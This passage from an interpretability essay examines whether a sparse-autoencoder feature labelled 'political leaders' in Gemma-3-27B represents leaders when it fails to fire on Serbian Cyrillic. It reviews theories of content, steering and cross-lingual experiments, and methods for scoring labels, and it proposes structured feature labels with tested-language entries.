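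Firing records can't show what later layers do with a feature, because it can carry information that no later layer uses. For example, the toy features A and B had directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If every later layer responds only to the second number in the activation vector, the model would make the same predictions without feature A, even if A fired on all texts about political leaders and no others.

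Two features can also fire on the same texts but have different effects. One might make words like "parliament" more likely, while the other makes "he" or "she" more likely. A labeller who saw only the passages that activate them would give both the same label.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a way to test whether part of a model represents a property in the stricter, philosophical sense. There are three criteria:

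1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding regards these as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a complete definition.

To test for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe works on new texts, the activations and the property share at least some mutual information. Usher's theory also relies on mutual information, but unlike Harding's other two tests, it doesn't involve changing a system's internal states.

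An intervention that Harding calls "ablate" tests whether the model uses information about a property. It changes an activation vector so that probes become less certain about that property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

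The "correct" intervention tests for misrepresentation by moving the probes' predictions towards the truth. If the output improves in a way that fits the property, the original activations misrepresented it. Harding imagines that BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, pushing the activations towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

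If h is the activation vector, a is the intervention and g is a probe, the two interventions must satisfy:

ablate: H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

correct: D(p, g(a(h))) < D(p, g(h))

Here, H is entropy, which measures the probe's uncertainty, p is the true answer, and D measures how far the probe's prediction is from p. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information, so Harding requires these conditions to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. In practice, researchers would have to settle for training several such probes.

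If the feature has the general content, a "no" from the probes for the Cyrillic sentence about Hu is an error, because the sentence is about political leaders. Correcting it should then improve the model's output. The restricted content covers only sentences in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian that are about political leaders, so a "no" from a probe for that content is already right.

Harding's test applies to the whole activation vector, though, not to a single feature. The vector at layer 53 might contain plenty of information about political leaders even when feature 3041 doesn't fire, just as Gemma still had information about the first letter of "short" when the feature for that letter didn't fire. In that case the layer wouldn't misrepresent the sentence, though the feature might.

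Another problem is distinguishing misrepresentation from a lack of information. Harding measures how much information a single vector carries by how certain a probe's prediction is, so a prediction of 50% counts as no information. But if only one text in ten is about political leaders, a good probe that gets no information from a vector should predict the base rate, 10%. The entropy of that prediction is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for 50%, so the vector counts as fairly informative on Harding's measure even though the probe got no information from it.

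### When triggers and effects differ

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared what activates a feature with what the feature does to the output. They wrote some descriptions of features from the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. They wrote others from the tokens that the feature's direction favours, or from the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature.

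Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and others that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature responded more strongly to the first set. The output test amplified the feature and, separately, two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of generated texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

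Descriptions based on triggering passages usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the tokens that the direction promotes. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests:

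| How the descriptions compared | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They described different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description was more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature fired mainly on text about business competition but promoted words about war. This combination suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the text that activates the feature, or only on the words it promotes, would miss half of what the feature does.

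Feature 3041 could be one of the cases where the effect is more general than the trigger. Its label may already reflect both, since Neuronpedia also gives its labelling model the tokens that a feature promotes. But the comparison by hand was about subject matter, so it doesn't show how often a feature has a wider effect across scripts.

Researchers can also use a feature's output tokens to find triggers missing from its firing record. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's text collection and built prompts from the tokens these features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. If a feature never fires across a large collection, the reason may therefore be only that the collection lacks the right text.

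Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied how features' triggers differ from their effects at each layer. Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's triggering tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when they strongly activate the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

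In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both.

An early feature that fired on "primary" had almost no useful effect on the output. Forcing it to a very high value made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from the word "primary". A later feature, for "hair", had an input score of zero, but setting it to a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

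Feature 3041 is at layer 53 of 62, about 85% of the way through the network, where features with high output scores are common. This fits the earlier guess that the feature may be partly about the words that come next. But a low input score doesn't mean a feature has no clear trigger. A feature that fires at the full stop after sentences about presidents would have an input score of zero if its direction favours words like "government", even if "political leaders" describes its triggers perfectly.

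Choosing features by output score also improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B without this selection and 0.546 with it. The benchmark's creators had reported only 0.191 at that layer, so a comparison with their figure would overstate the effect of the selection. At layer 31, the selection raised the score less, from 0.387 to 0.470.

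More recent work supports this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it. Features whose directions closely resemble a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. So if the SAE has a separate feature for leaders in Serbian Cyrillic, with a direction like feature 3041's, the later layers may treat the two almost identically.

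### Features and concepts that work across languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether later layers use the same features in different languages. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the answers through a second network that approximates the model's MLP layers using 30 million features. In all three languages, features for "opposite" and "small" led to features for "large". Separate features tracked the language and helped select the right word.

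They grouped 27 features in their diagrams as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three. So a feature can be active in a language without having much effect there. Activity may also exaggerate how much languages share. Jermyn and Gurnee found in *Features & In-context learning* that the overlap between translations grows with text length, perhaps partly because of spurious firing.

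Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they suppressed the "opposite" features and activated "synonym" features found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with ones for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. When they replaced the language features, the model answered the same question in a different language.

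English was still something of a default in the model. Features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to English words, while word selection in other languages depended more on separate features. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successful ones.

Studies of other models have found a similar division. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) examined models trained on different mixtures of languages and found that their representations were nearly identical across languages until the later layers turned them into words in a particular language. *The Same but Different* found evidence of shared circuits in a case study of English and Chinese grammar.

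Another method is to copy activity from one prompt into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, on pairs of translation tasks. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the activation vector at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. Over 200 pairs, the result depended on the layer:

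| Layer copied | What the second prompt then produced |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language therefore entered the vector before the concept did. To transfer only the concept, the researchers instead copied activity from the word being translated, at one layer and every layer after it. When they started at any of the first 16 layers, the model usually produced "book" in Chinese.

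This could still mean that the model had stored the German word for "book" and translated it directly into Chinese. So Dumas and colleagues averaged the activity for "book" across five pairs of languages, including some written in different scripts. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a confusing mixture, but the model translated better from the average than from a single pair's activity. Averaging over different examples with the languages fixed didn't improve translation. The model could also write definitions from averaged activity. They found the same improvement in translation in several other models, though they tested only simple concepts.

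These experiments make it plausible that later layers can use information about political leaders in any script. But copying whole vectors would be a poor test of feature 3041. Layer 53 of 62 is at about the same relative depth as layer 27 of 32, where the copied vector carried the language as well as the concept. If someone copied the vector from the English sentence about Hu into the Cyrillic run, the model would probably continue in English, and feature 3041 might play no part in that change.

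In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) worked with individual SAE features instead. They studied gender, number, tense and other grammatical concepts in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using data in 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that most influenced its prediction. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential features in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

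Switching off every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average performance to 61%. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small group accounted for most of the drop. But this shows only that the probes depended on those features. A probe isn't part of the model, so the experiment doesn't meet Harding's criterion of use.

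In a translation experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature to an artificial value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a verb's tense or a pronoun's gender in the translation, generally without affecting other grammatical concepts. However, some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. They suggest that representing a concept and using it to generate text may be different things.

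### Switching on feature 3041 in Cyrillic

The same kind of intervention could show what feature 3041 would do in Serbian Cyrillic. A researcher would add its direction to the model's activations at the end of the Cyrillic sentence about Hu and see how the predictions change. The possible results include these:

| Change in the model's predictions | Feature's effect | Did silence make the predictions worse? |
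|---|---|---|
| More about leaders in Serbian Cyrillic, and the actual next words become more likely | general | yes |
| More about leaders in Serbian Cyrillic, but the actual next words don't become more likely | general | no sign that it did |
| More words in English | restricted | probably not |
| Almost no change | none detected | no sign that it did |

If the model writes more about leaders in Serbian Cyrillic, the later layers can use the feature's direction in that script, so the feature has a general effect even though its trigger may be restricted. This would support general content on a theory like Millikan's, though training history would still matter. It would change little on Neander's theory, which bases content on what the feature responds to.

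If forcing the feature on makes the model write about leaders, that doesn't show that the feature should have been active. Forcing it on in a weather report would probably have the same effect, and it should be inactive there. A better test is whether forcing the feature on improves the model's predictions. Suppose the next word is "председник" and the intervention raises its probability from 10% to 20%. The model's loss on that word then falls by one bit, so the feature's inactivity was making the prediction worse. If the probability stays at 10%, another feature may already be supplying the information.

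If the model shifts towards English words, the feature's effect also seems restricted. The later layers would be processing the Cyrillic text as if it were in a form on which the feature normally fires. The feature's activity on Serbian Cyrillic would then be harmful, which would fit the possibility that training suppressed it there.

But the shift to English might only reflect how strongly the feature was activated. If Gemma, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses English as a default, then activating almost any concept strongly enough could overwhelm the parts of the model that select another language. Feature 3041 fires naturally on the Russian version of the sentence, so both proposed contents include Russian. If adding the same amount of activity there also produces English words, the English words in the Serbian Cyrillic run are no reason to exclude Serbian Cyrillic from the feature's content.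 The shift supports the restricted content only if it happens in Serbian Cyrillic and not in Russian or Latin-script Serbian.

A shift towards Russian would be harder to detect. The model often writes a Serbian word as several tokens, and the first might be a fragment such as "пред", which also begins many Russian words. An experimenter would have to let the model write whole words before judging which language it was using.

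None of these results would show that feature 3041 is the model's main way of representing political leaders. Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour under the conditions tested from evidence that identifies *the* mechanism behind it. The effect might also differ in other sentences.

### Activity that may never occur naturally

One objection to this kind of experiment is that feature 3041 may never fire on Serbian Cyrillic unless someone forces it to. In that case, training could not have shaped how the later layers respond to this combination. Even if they respond sensibly, that may be a side effect of how they handle other text. On a theory that bases functions on past effects, an effect that has never occurred can't be the feature's function.

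Researchers also often have to make features unusually active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "opposite" with "synonym", they set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, though the change took effect at about four times. Brinkmann and colleagues usually needed values outside the range they had observed and had to adjust them for each concept and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

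A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic's researchers fixed it at ten times its maximum activation, the model said it was the bridge. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) conclude that the model actively uses this feature to produce its output. The experiment shows that the feature can change what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

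A researcher could avoid extreme values by setting feature 3041 to the activation that the Latin version of the same sentence produces, though combining that activation with Cyrillic text could still be unnatural. The experiments by Dumas and colleagues give some reason to think this needn't ruin the test. The later layers translated their averaged vectors better than ordinary ones, even though no single prompt had produced the averaged vectors.

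If the objection holds, forced activity in Serbian Cyrillic can't show whether the feature's content is general or restricted, since the shift towards English would be just as artificial.

Switching a feature off in a sentence where it already fires adds no activity. If switching off feature 3041 makes predictions worse on the Latin-script sentence, the model uses the feature in Serbian. This test isn't possible on the Cyrillic version of that sentence, because the feature doesn't fire there and has at most a little activity below the threshold to remove. But the features that Karne tested at layer 53 fired on about two thirds of Serbian Cyrillic sentences. If feature 3041 fires on any other Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a leader, researchers could switch it off there and see how the model's predictions change.

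## What a feature label should claim

Most people who use features never run experiments like these. They look up a feature in a directory such as Neuronpedia and rely on its label. The label "political leaders" could be read as any of three different claims, and each would give a different meaning to the fact that feature 3041 did not activate on the Cyrillic sentence about Hu.

A content claim is that the feature represents political leaders, in whatever form the text is written. If that is true, it was an error that the feature didn't fire on the Serbian text. A firing claim is that the feature fires on texts about political leaders and not on others. The Serbian text is then evidence against the label, whether or not the model made an error. A usefulness claim is only that "political leaders" is a good description of the feature for some purpose, such as steering the model. One missed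 text hardly matters for that purpose unless it involves Serbian.

### What each claim has going for it

Only a claim about content lets us say that the feature made a mistake, and an auditor whose "deception" feature stays silent wants to know whether it has. Such a claim also connects facts that a firing record does not. Williams and colleagues describe content as what makes sense of the chain of causes inside a system. If feature 3041 represents leaders, we can see why it fires after a president's name and why later layers might then predict "parliament". But theories of content differ on what this feature represents, and several can't be applied without facts about Gemma's training that nobody has published.

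A firing claim needs none of those facts. Anyone with the model can check it, and an auditor can use firing rates alone to work out how much to update their beliefs when the feature fires or doesn't. Karne reads labels as claims of this kind, predicting that a feature will fire on the labelled content however it is written. Taken literally, such a claim is false of nearly every feature, because hardly any feature fires on all texts about a subject and no others. To make it true, we have to give rates and say which texts they come from, and a two-word label is too short to include either.

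The case for the usefulness claim is strongest if there is no fact about what a feature represents beyond how it works and when it fires. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a similar view about minds and brains.

### Content as a gloss

Egan set out the view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) and summarized it as three claims in a precis on the *Brains Blog*. Calling a state a representation doesn't commit us to any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had different content, or none. And we always attribute content to a state for some practical purpose.

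An adding machine adds because we can match its physical states with numbers in such a way that the states matched with 2 and 3 cause the state matched with 5. The matching compactly describes how the machine's causes are organised, and Egan sees little point in asking whether the machine *really* represents the number 2. Egan treats theories of vision similarly. Such a theory describes a calculation, the mechanism that performs it, and the things in the animal's surroundings that normally go with each state of the mechanism. That is enough to explain how the animal sees. Saying that one of the states "represents an edge" adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the calculation with the ability the scientist set out to explain.

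Feature 3041's calculation is a weighted sum, a threshold and whatever later layers do with the result. Its surroundings are the texts on which it fires. Egan's view implies that a researcher who knew all this would miss nothing by not knowing what the feature "really" represents. The view arguably suits language models better than brains, because researchers can write down a model's entire calculation.

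What counts as an error also depends on the gloss. Once we say that a state represents edges, we can count it as correct when an edge caused it and mistaken otherwise. Egan applies this to the frog in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. A scientist explaining the frog's place in its environment will probably say that its state represents flies, while one explaining how its eyes work may prefer small, dark, moving things. Similarly, someone studying how Gemma follows a topic from one language to another might give feature 3041 the general content and count its inactivity as a mistake. Someone studying what triggers the feature might choose the restricted content and see no mistake, and if Egan is right, neither researcher has overlooked anything.

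Still, not every gloss will do. Egan points out that we couldn't interpret a system's states as stock prices unless they tracked the market, and "weather" would be a bad label for feature 3041 whatever our purpose. Egan also allows a gloss to serve as a placeholder that guides research until someone works out the mechanism. A label written from a few snippets is such a placeholder, though people often treat it as the finished result.

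Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't find the vehicles without attributing content. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with a stimulus, provisionally take the signal to represent it, and then revise their view of both. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the correlation is part of the theory, but that a provisional content can help scientists find a vehicle without being an essential property of it. Sparse autoencoders support Egan, because their training finds directions using only reconstruction error and sparsity, and the labels come afterwards. Researchers do use content, though, when they decide that two features, such as the ones for lower-case and capital L, belong together.

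Orlandi (2026) raises a different objection in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book. Even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. The same applies to feature 3041, and the theories may disagree about what it represents only because most of them are wrong.

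### Does pragmatism collapse into its rivals?

In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, a reply to an earlier talk by Egan, Karen Neander (2015) argues that this sort of pragmatism is unstable and tends to turn into one of three positions it was meant to replace. Dualists hold that content is a basic part of reality that nothing else explains. Eliminativists hold that content doesn't exist and that science should stop mentioning it. Naturalists such as Fodor, Millikan and Neander hold that content is real and depends on more ordinary facts. Neander's own theory bases it on what a state was selected to respond to.

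Pragmatists claim that the right content depends on our explanatory aims, which raises a worry about dualism. An aim is a mental state that also has content, since wanting to explain vision is different from wanting to explain recessions. A pragmatist who leaves that content unexplained seems to be treating it as basic. The worry is less pressing for feature labels, because the aims belong to people and the features belong to a model. Neander accepts that one could be a pragmatist about parts of a mechanism and a realist about whole people, but adds that we would then need a different account of people's thoughts.

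The other two depend on whether talk of content will stay useful. A pragmatist who expects scientists to drop it eventually is an eliminativist who accepts it for now. A pragmatist who expects it to stay useful in the long run has to explain how it could if nothing real corresponds to it. Neander adds that if two methods of explaining a toad's behaviour were equally good but required different contents, we could say that the toad's state really has one content relative to the first method and the other relative to the second.

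Neander also denies that every purpose counts. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to explain a toad's role in its habitat, but the toad itself doesn't need that concept. By the same reasoning, an auditor's interest in deception is no reason to think that any feature represents deception. This seems right to me, so I think the pragmatist should count only purposes that involve explaining how the model works.

 

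For labels, the slide into naturalism is the most serious of the three, because a description that keeps working must track something real. But that could be the feature's firing rates and its effects on later layers. A pragmatist can accept those facts and still deny that they favour the general content over the restricted one. Naturalists need to show that these facts, perhaps together with the training history, determine which content the feature has.

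### Living with several contents

A naturalist could also accept that a state's content is indeterminate. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a state can have several contents at once without being defective. Bergman calls the set of contents that a theory allows a state its "indeterminacy profile". The frog's profile includes "there is a speck flitting by" and "there is an insect flitting by". Each content sets its own standard of correctness, so when the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct by the first standard and incorrect by the second. Correctness then depends on how far, and in which respects, an episode resembles the ones that helped the frog's ancestors.

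Some contents in a profile also suit particular purposes better than others. The frog's state is better evidence of a speck than of an insect, but snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. Bergman suggests quantifying these differences. On this view, people who name a single content are using a convenient shorthand, chosen for the kind of practical reasons Egan describes. Bergman earlier defended indeterminacy by comparing it to vagueness, but now thinks the two are probably different.

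Bergman borrows an example from Manolo Martínez that resembles the Serbian case. Suppose a speck moves too fast for any frog to catch. The frog's ancestors never caught such specks, so several rules for interpreting the frog's state fit every past success but give different results for this speck. If feature 3041 never fired on Serbian Cyrillic during training, the general and restricted contents correspond to two such rules.

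The indeterminacy harms an auditor more than it harms a frog. When feature 3041 fires, both contents suggest that the text is about a leader, so it doesn't matter which we choose. When it doesn't fire, the two contents suggest different things about the text, and a label that gives only one of them hides this. If Bergman is right, a label should describe the content as unsettled and include the relevant numbers.

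### How researchers score labels

Existing scores mostly test a label as a claim about when the feature fires. In an influential early method, Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations.

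*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted, and 50% of the firings were on text that fitted. One neuron, whose explanation was days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Explanations with higher scores from GPT-4 did not do better in this test.

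Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because they are scoring the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Someone scoring a feature as a detector of its subject would use the two words the other way round:

| Quantity | Name when scoring the label | Name when scoring the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts on the subject where the feature fires | precision | recall |
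| Share of firings that are on texts about the subject | recall | precision |

Misses lower the quantity in the top row, and false alarms lower the quantity in the row below. For Karne's features at layer 53, switching from English to Serbian Cyrillic lowers the top quantity but barely changes the lower one. A single combined score would hide that difference.

Most labelling since then has used pipelines such as Delphi, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They found that labels written from a feature's strongest firings are specific but leave out much of its weaker activity, while labels written from firings of all strengths cover more but can be too broad. To score a label, they usually use 100 texts on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it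 doesn't.

Four proposed tests check whether a label separates texts that make the feature fire from texts that don't. In detection, a language model reads the label and predicts which texts make the feature fire. Fuzzing marks particular tokens in each text, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on them. Surprisal scoring checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the firing texts when it is given the label. Embedding scoring uses the label as a search query and checks whether the firing texts match it better than the other texts do.

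The weak point is the 100 texts on which the feature doesn't fire. The test can find misses only if some of these texts are about the labelled subject, and random texts rarely are. If Serbian Cyrillic makes up 0.07% of a collection and a tenth of it is about political leaders, the chance that 100 random texts include even one such text is about 0.7%, and that text would change only one result in 200. A feature that never fired on Serbian Cyrillic would get nearly the same score as one that always did. Huang and colleagues make the same point about a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to choose these texts.

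Their fifth method, intervention scoring, looks at effects instead. They change a feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely a description of the effect becomes to a second model that reads the result:

S = average of [log p(description | text with the change) − log p(description | text without it)]

They compare features only at the same strength of intervention, because a strong enough intervention makes almost any effect easy to describe. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, although nobody could find a simple pattern in the texts that activated it. Huang and colleagues had also tested effects. In one test, they gave the model a prompt about the year after 2023, but set some neurons to the values they had in a prompt about the year after 2000. If those neurons encoded the year, the model should have answered 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen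 on the basis of their explanations did no better than random ones.

This is roughly what each method can detect:

| Method | Firing outside the label | Silence within the label | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's guesses | partly | hardly | no |
| Sentence tests by Huang and colleagues | yes | yes, in English | no |
| Detection, fuzzing, surprisal, embedding | yes | hardly, with random texts | no |
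| Intervention scoring | no | no | yes |
| Matched translations by Karne | partly | yes, across scripts | no |

Karne reports that PRISM, a method Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows several descriptions for one feature. A feature that responds to leaders and to film stars could then have a description for each. The two descriptions may predict the feature's firing better, but together they still have the content "leaders or film stars", and they give us no way to call the response to film stars a mistake. If the descriptions come from passages on which the feature fires, as labels usually do, adding more of them won't show where it doesn't fire.

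Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use natural language autoencoders to translate a whole activation vector into a written explanation. For the Cyrillic sentence about Hu, the explanation might mention a political leader even though feature 3041 is inactive. That would be a reason to think the information had reached layer 53 in some other form, but we would learn little about the feature. Karne warns that these explanations too could be accurate on familiar inputs and wrong on others without anyone noticing.

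### A label with separate entries

Vague wording in labels also causes trouble. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, and they found "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations. Gemini's label for feature 3041, "political leaders or figures", also leaves it unclear whether a retired senator or a famous protester counts. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, describing features in a structured language. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, and shorter and more consistent.

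A more precise phrase would still leave out how the feature behaves in Serbian. It would be better to give a label separate entries for the proposed concept, the forms of text that someone has tested, the effect on output, and whatever nobody has tested. For feature 3041, the descriptive entries would look like this:

| Entry | Feature 3041 |
|---|---|
| Where it is | Gemma-3-27B, layer 53, *Gemma Scope 2* autoencoder with 16,384 features |
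| Concept | political leaders (two labelling models, May 2026) |
| Content | undecided between leaders in any form and leaders in some forms only |
| Effect on output | unknown |
| Untested | all other languages and scripts; words before the end of the sentence |

The date matters because Neuronpedia can change a label without giving it a new version number. Karne saved copies for that reason.

The firing entries need two sets of figures, because the rates that Karne published are averages over all the features in the test at that layer:

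| Form | Feature 3041 on its subject | Average feature on its subject | Feature 3041 on unrelated text | Average feature on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | fired on 1 of 1 | 92.7% | unknown | 5.5% |
| Russian | fired on 1 of 1 | 84.6% | unknown | 4.9% |
| Serbian Latin | fired on 1 of 1 | 74.4% | unknown | 4.7% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | fired on 0 of 1 | 65.4% | unknown | 3.7% |

The table shows how little we know about this feature. Even the results for English and Russian are uninformative, because Karne picked pairs in which the feature had already fired in both languages.

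For Serbian Cyrillic, the average sets only loose limits on how often feature 3041 fires. It should fire on about 65% of texts on its subject if all the features are equally reliable, and on none if each feature either always fires or never does. Karne has released the sentences and the code, so other researchers could supply some of the missing figures without collecting new text.

The content entry should stay undecided even if the firing rates were exact, because firing rates alone can't determine what a feature represents. A researcher who accepts a particular theory of content could fill in the entry and name the theory.

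### Silence in an untested language

Suppose an auditor runs a Georgian text through Gemma and feature 3041 doesn't activate. Nobody has tested the feature in Georgian, so the auditor can't conclude that the text isn't about political leaders. The auditor also can't conclude that the inactivity is an error, or that it is correct because the feature doesn't cover Georgian.

Suppose one text in ten is about leaders. If the feature not firing is as informative in Georgian as it is in English for the average feature, the probability that a Georgian text is about leaders falls from 10% to 0.9% when the feature doesn't fire. If the feature never fires on Georgian, the probability stays at 10%. Not firing was weaker evidence in the rarer forms that Karne tested, so a reasonable guess is between 3.8%, the figure for Serbian Cyrillic, and 10%. But this guess extrapolates from three languages, two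 of which are closely related.

A firing was about equally good evidence in each of the four tested forms. If Georgian is like them, the auditor would learn more from a firing. But the feature could instead respond to Georgian letters whatever the text is about.

An easy test would help with both problems, and it doesn't need translations. In an invented example, a researcher runs 10,000 random Georgian texts through the model, of which 1,000 are about leaders. The feature fires on 60, and a Georgian speaker finds that 50 of these are about leaders. The feature fires on 5% of the texts about leaders and about 0.1% of the others. A new Georgian text therefore has an 83% chance of being about leaders if the feature fires on it and a 9.6% chance if it doesn't, which is barely below the 10% base rate. The label could then state that auditors should take firings in Georgian seriously and ignore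 the absence of firing. If the feature had fired on none of the 10,000 texts, its not firing on a new text would be no evidence about the text's subject.

Likewise, if a "deception" feature does not activate in a language where nobody has tested it, the auditor should report "not tested" rather than "no deception found".

### Cost, and labels as search terms

One objection is that doing this for millions of features would be too expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million short labels costs $200, and autoencoders of this size have about a million features across the layers of Gemma-3-27B. Scoring the labels costs more. By their figures, detection with 100 texts per feature costs about $5,900 for a million features with an open Llama model, or about $55,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

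Adding languages doesn't have to multiply this work. Translations of a sentence share its subject, so a language model needs to classify the sentence only once as being about political leaders or not, and the result applies to every translation. Researchers then only need to run the translations through the model under study, and one run records every feature.

It is harder to find enough sentences. Only 33 of Karne's 300 are about politics or law. If a feature fired on 65% of those 33, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, and many subjects would have even fewer sentences. For those subjects, someone has to write new test sentences. This is worth doing mainly for features that people rely on, and the entry for any other feature can be "untested". AI agents could do much of the work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*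 (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them with specially written prompts. The system's explanations were better than ones written in a single attempt, and it keeps a record that other people can check.

Another objection is that short labels are mainly for searching. Someone looking for features to do with politics is well served by "political leaders" and doesn't want to read two tables first. Paulo and colleagues also think that shorter descriptions are generally more useful. This is a good reason to keep the short phrase as the feature's name, but not to treat it as a full description. A label that is easy to match with the right texts may still be inaccurate. Embedding scores, which treat a label as a search query, had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's ratings of how well labels described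 what features respond to, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores.

With separate entries, an auditor could search for every feature about deception that someone has tested in Serbian Cyrillic. People might still read only the name, but directories could make this less likely by showing the tested forms next to it in search results, for example "political leaders (English, Russian, Serbian; weaker in Cyrillic)". Feature 3041 has been tested on only one sentence in each form, so even that label would go beyond the evidence, and "political leaders (barely tested)" would be more accurate.

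## Experiments that would separate the answers

Anyone can test feature 3041 on more sentences, because the model, the autoencoder and Karne's data are all public. Finding out how such a feature develops is harder because it requires training new models. Several groups trained models for related purposes in 2025 and 2026, though they mostly studied facts and grammar.

### Choosing features and sentences

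Karne selected feature 3041 for how it fired on the sentence about Hu, so the feature's record is biased. It would be fairer to choose features by their labels and their firing on one set of English sentences, then measure how often they fire on new sentences in all four forms, including English. If feature 3041 then fired equally often in both Serbian scripts, its failure to fire on the sentence about Hu would look like chance, and there would be no boundary to explain.

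The people who decide which sentences are about political leaders should not be able to see when the feature fired. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a sentence that doesn't fit the hypothesis was never about a political leader.

If a feature fires on a share p of n sentences, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 sentences and a rate of 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which is too large to detect the average gap of nine points between the Serbian scripts. If 15% of sentences made the feature fire only in Latin script and 6% only in Cyrillic, a researcher would need about 200 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

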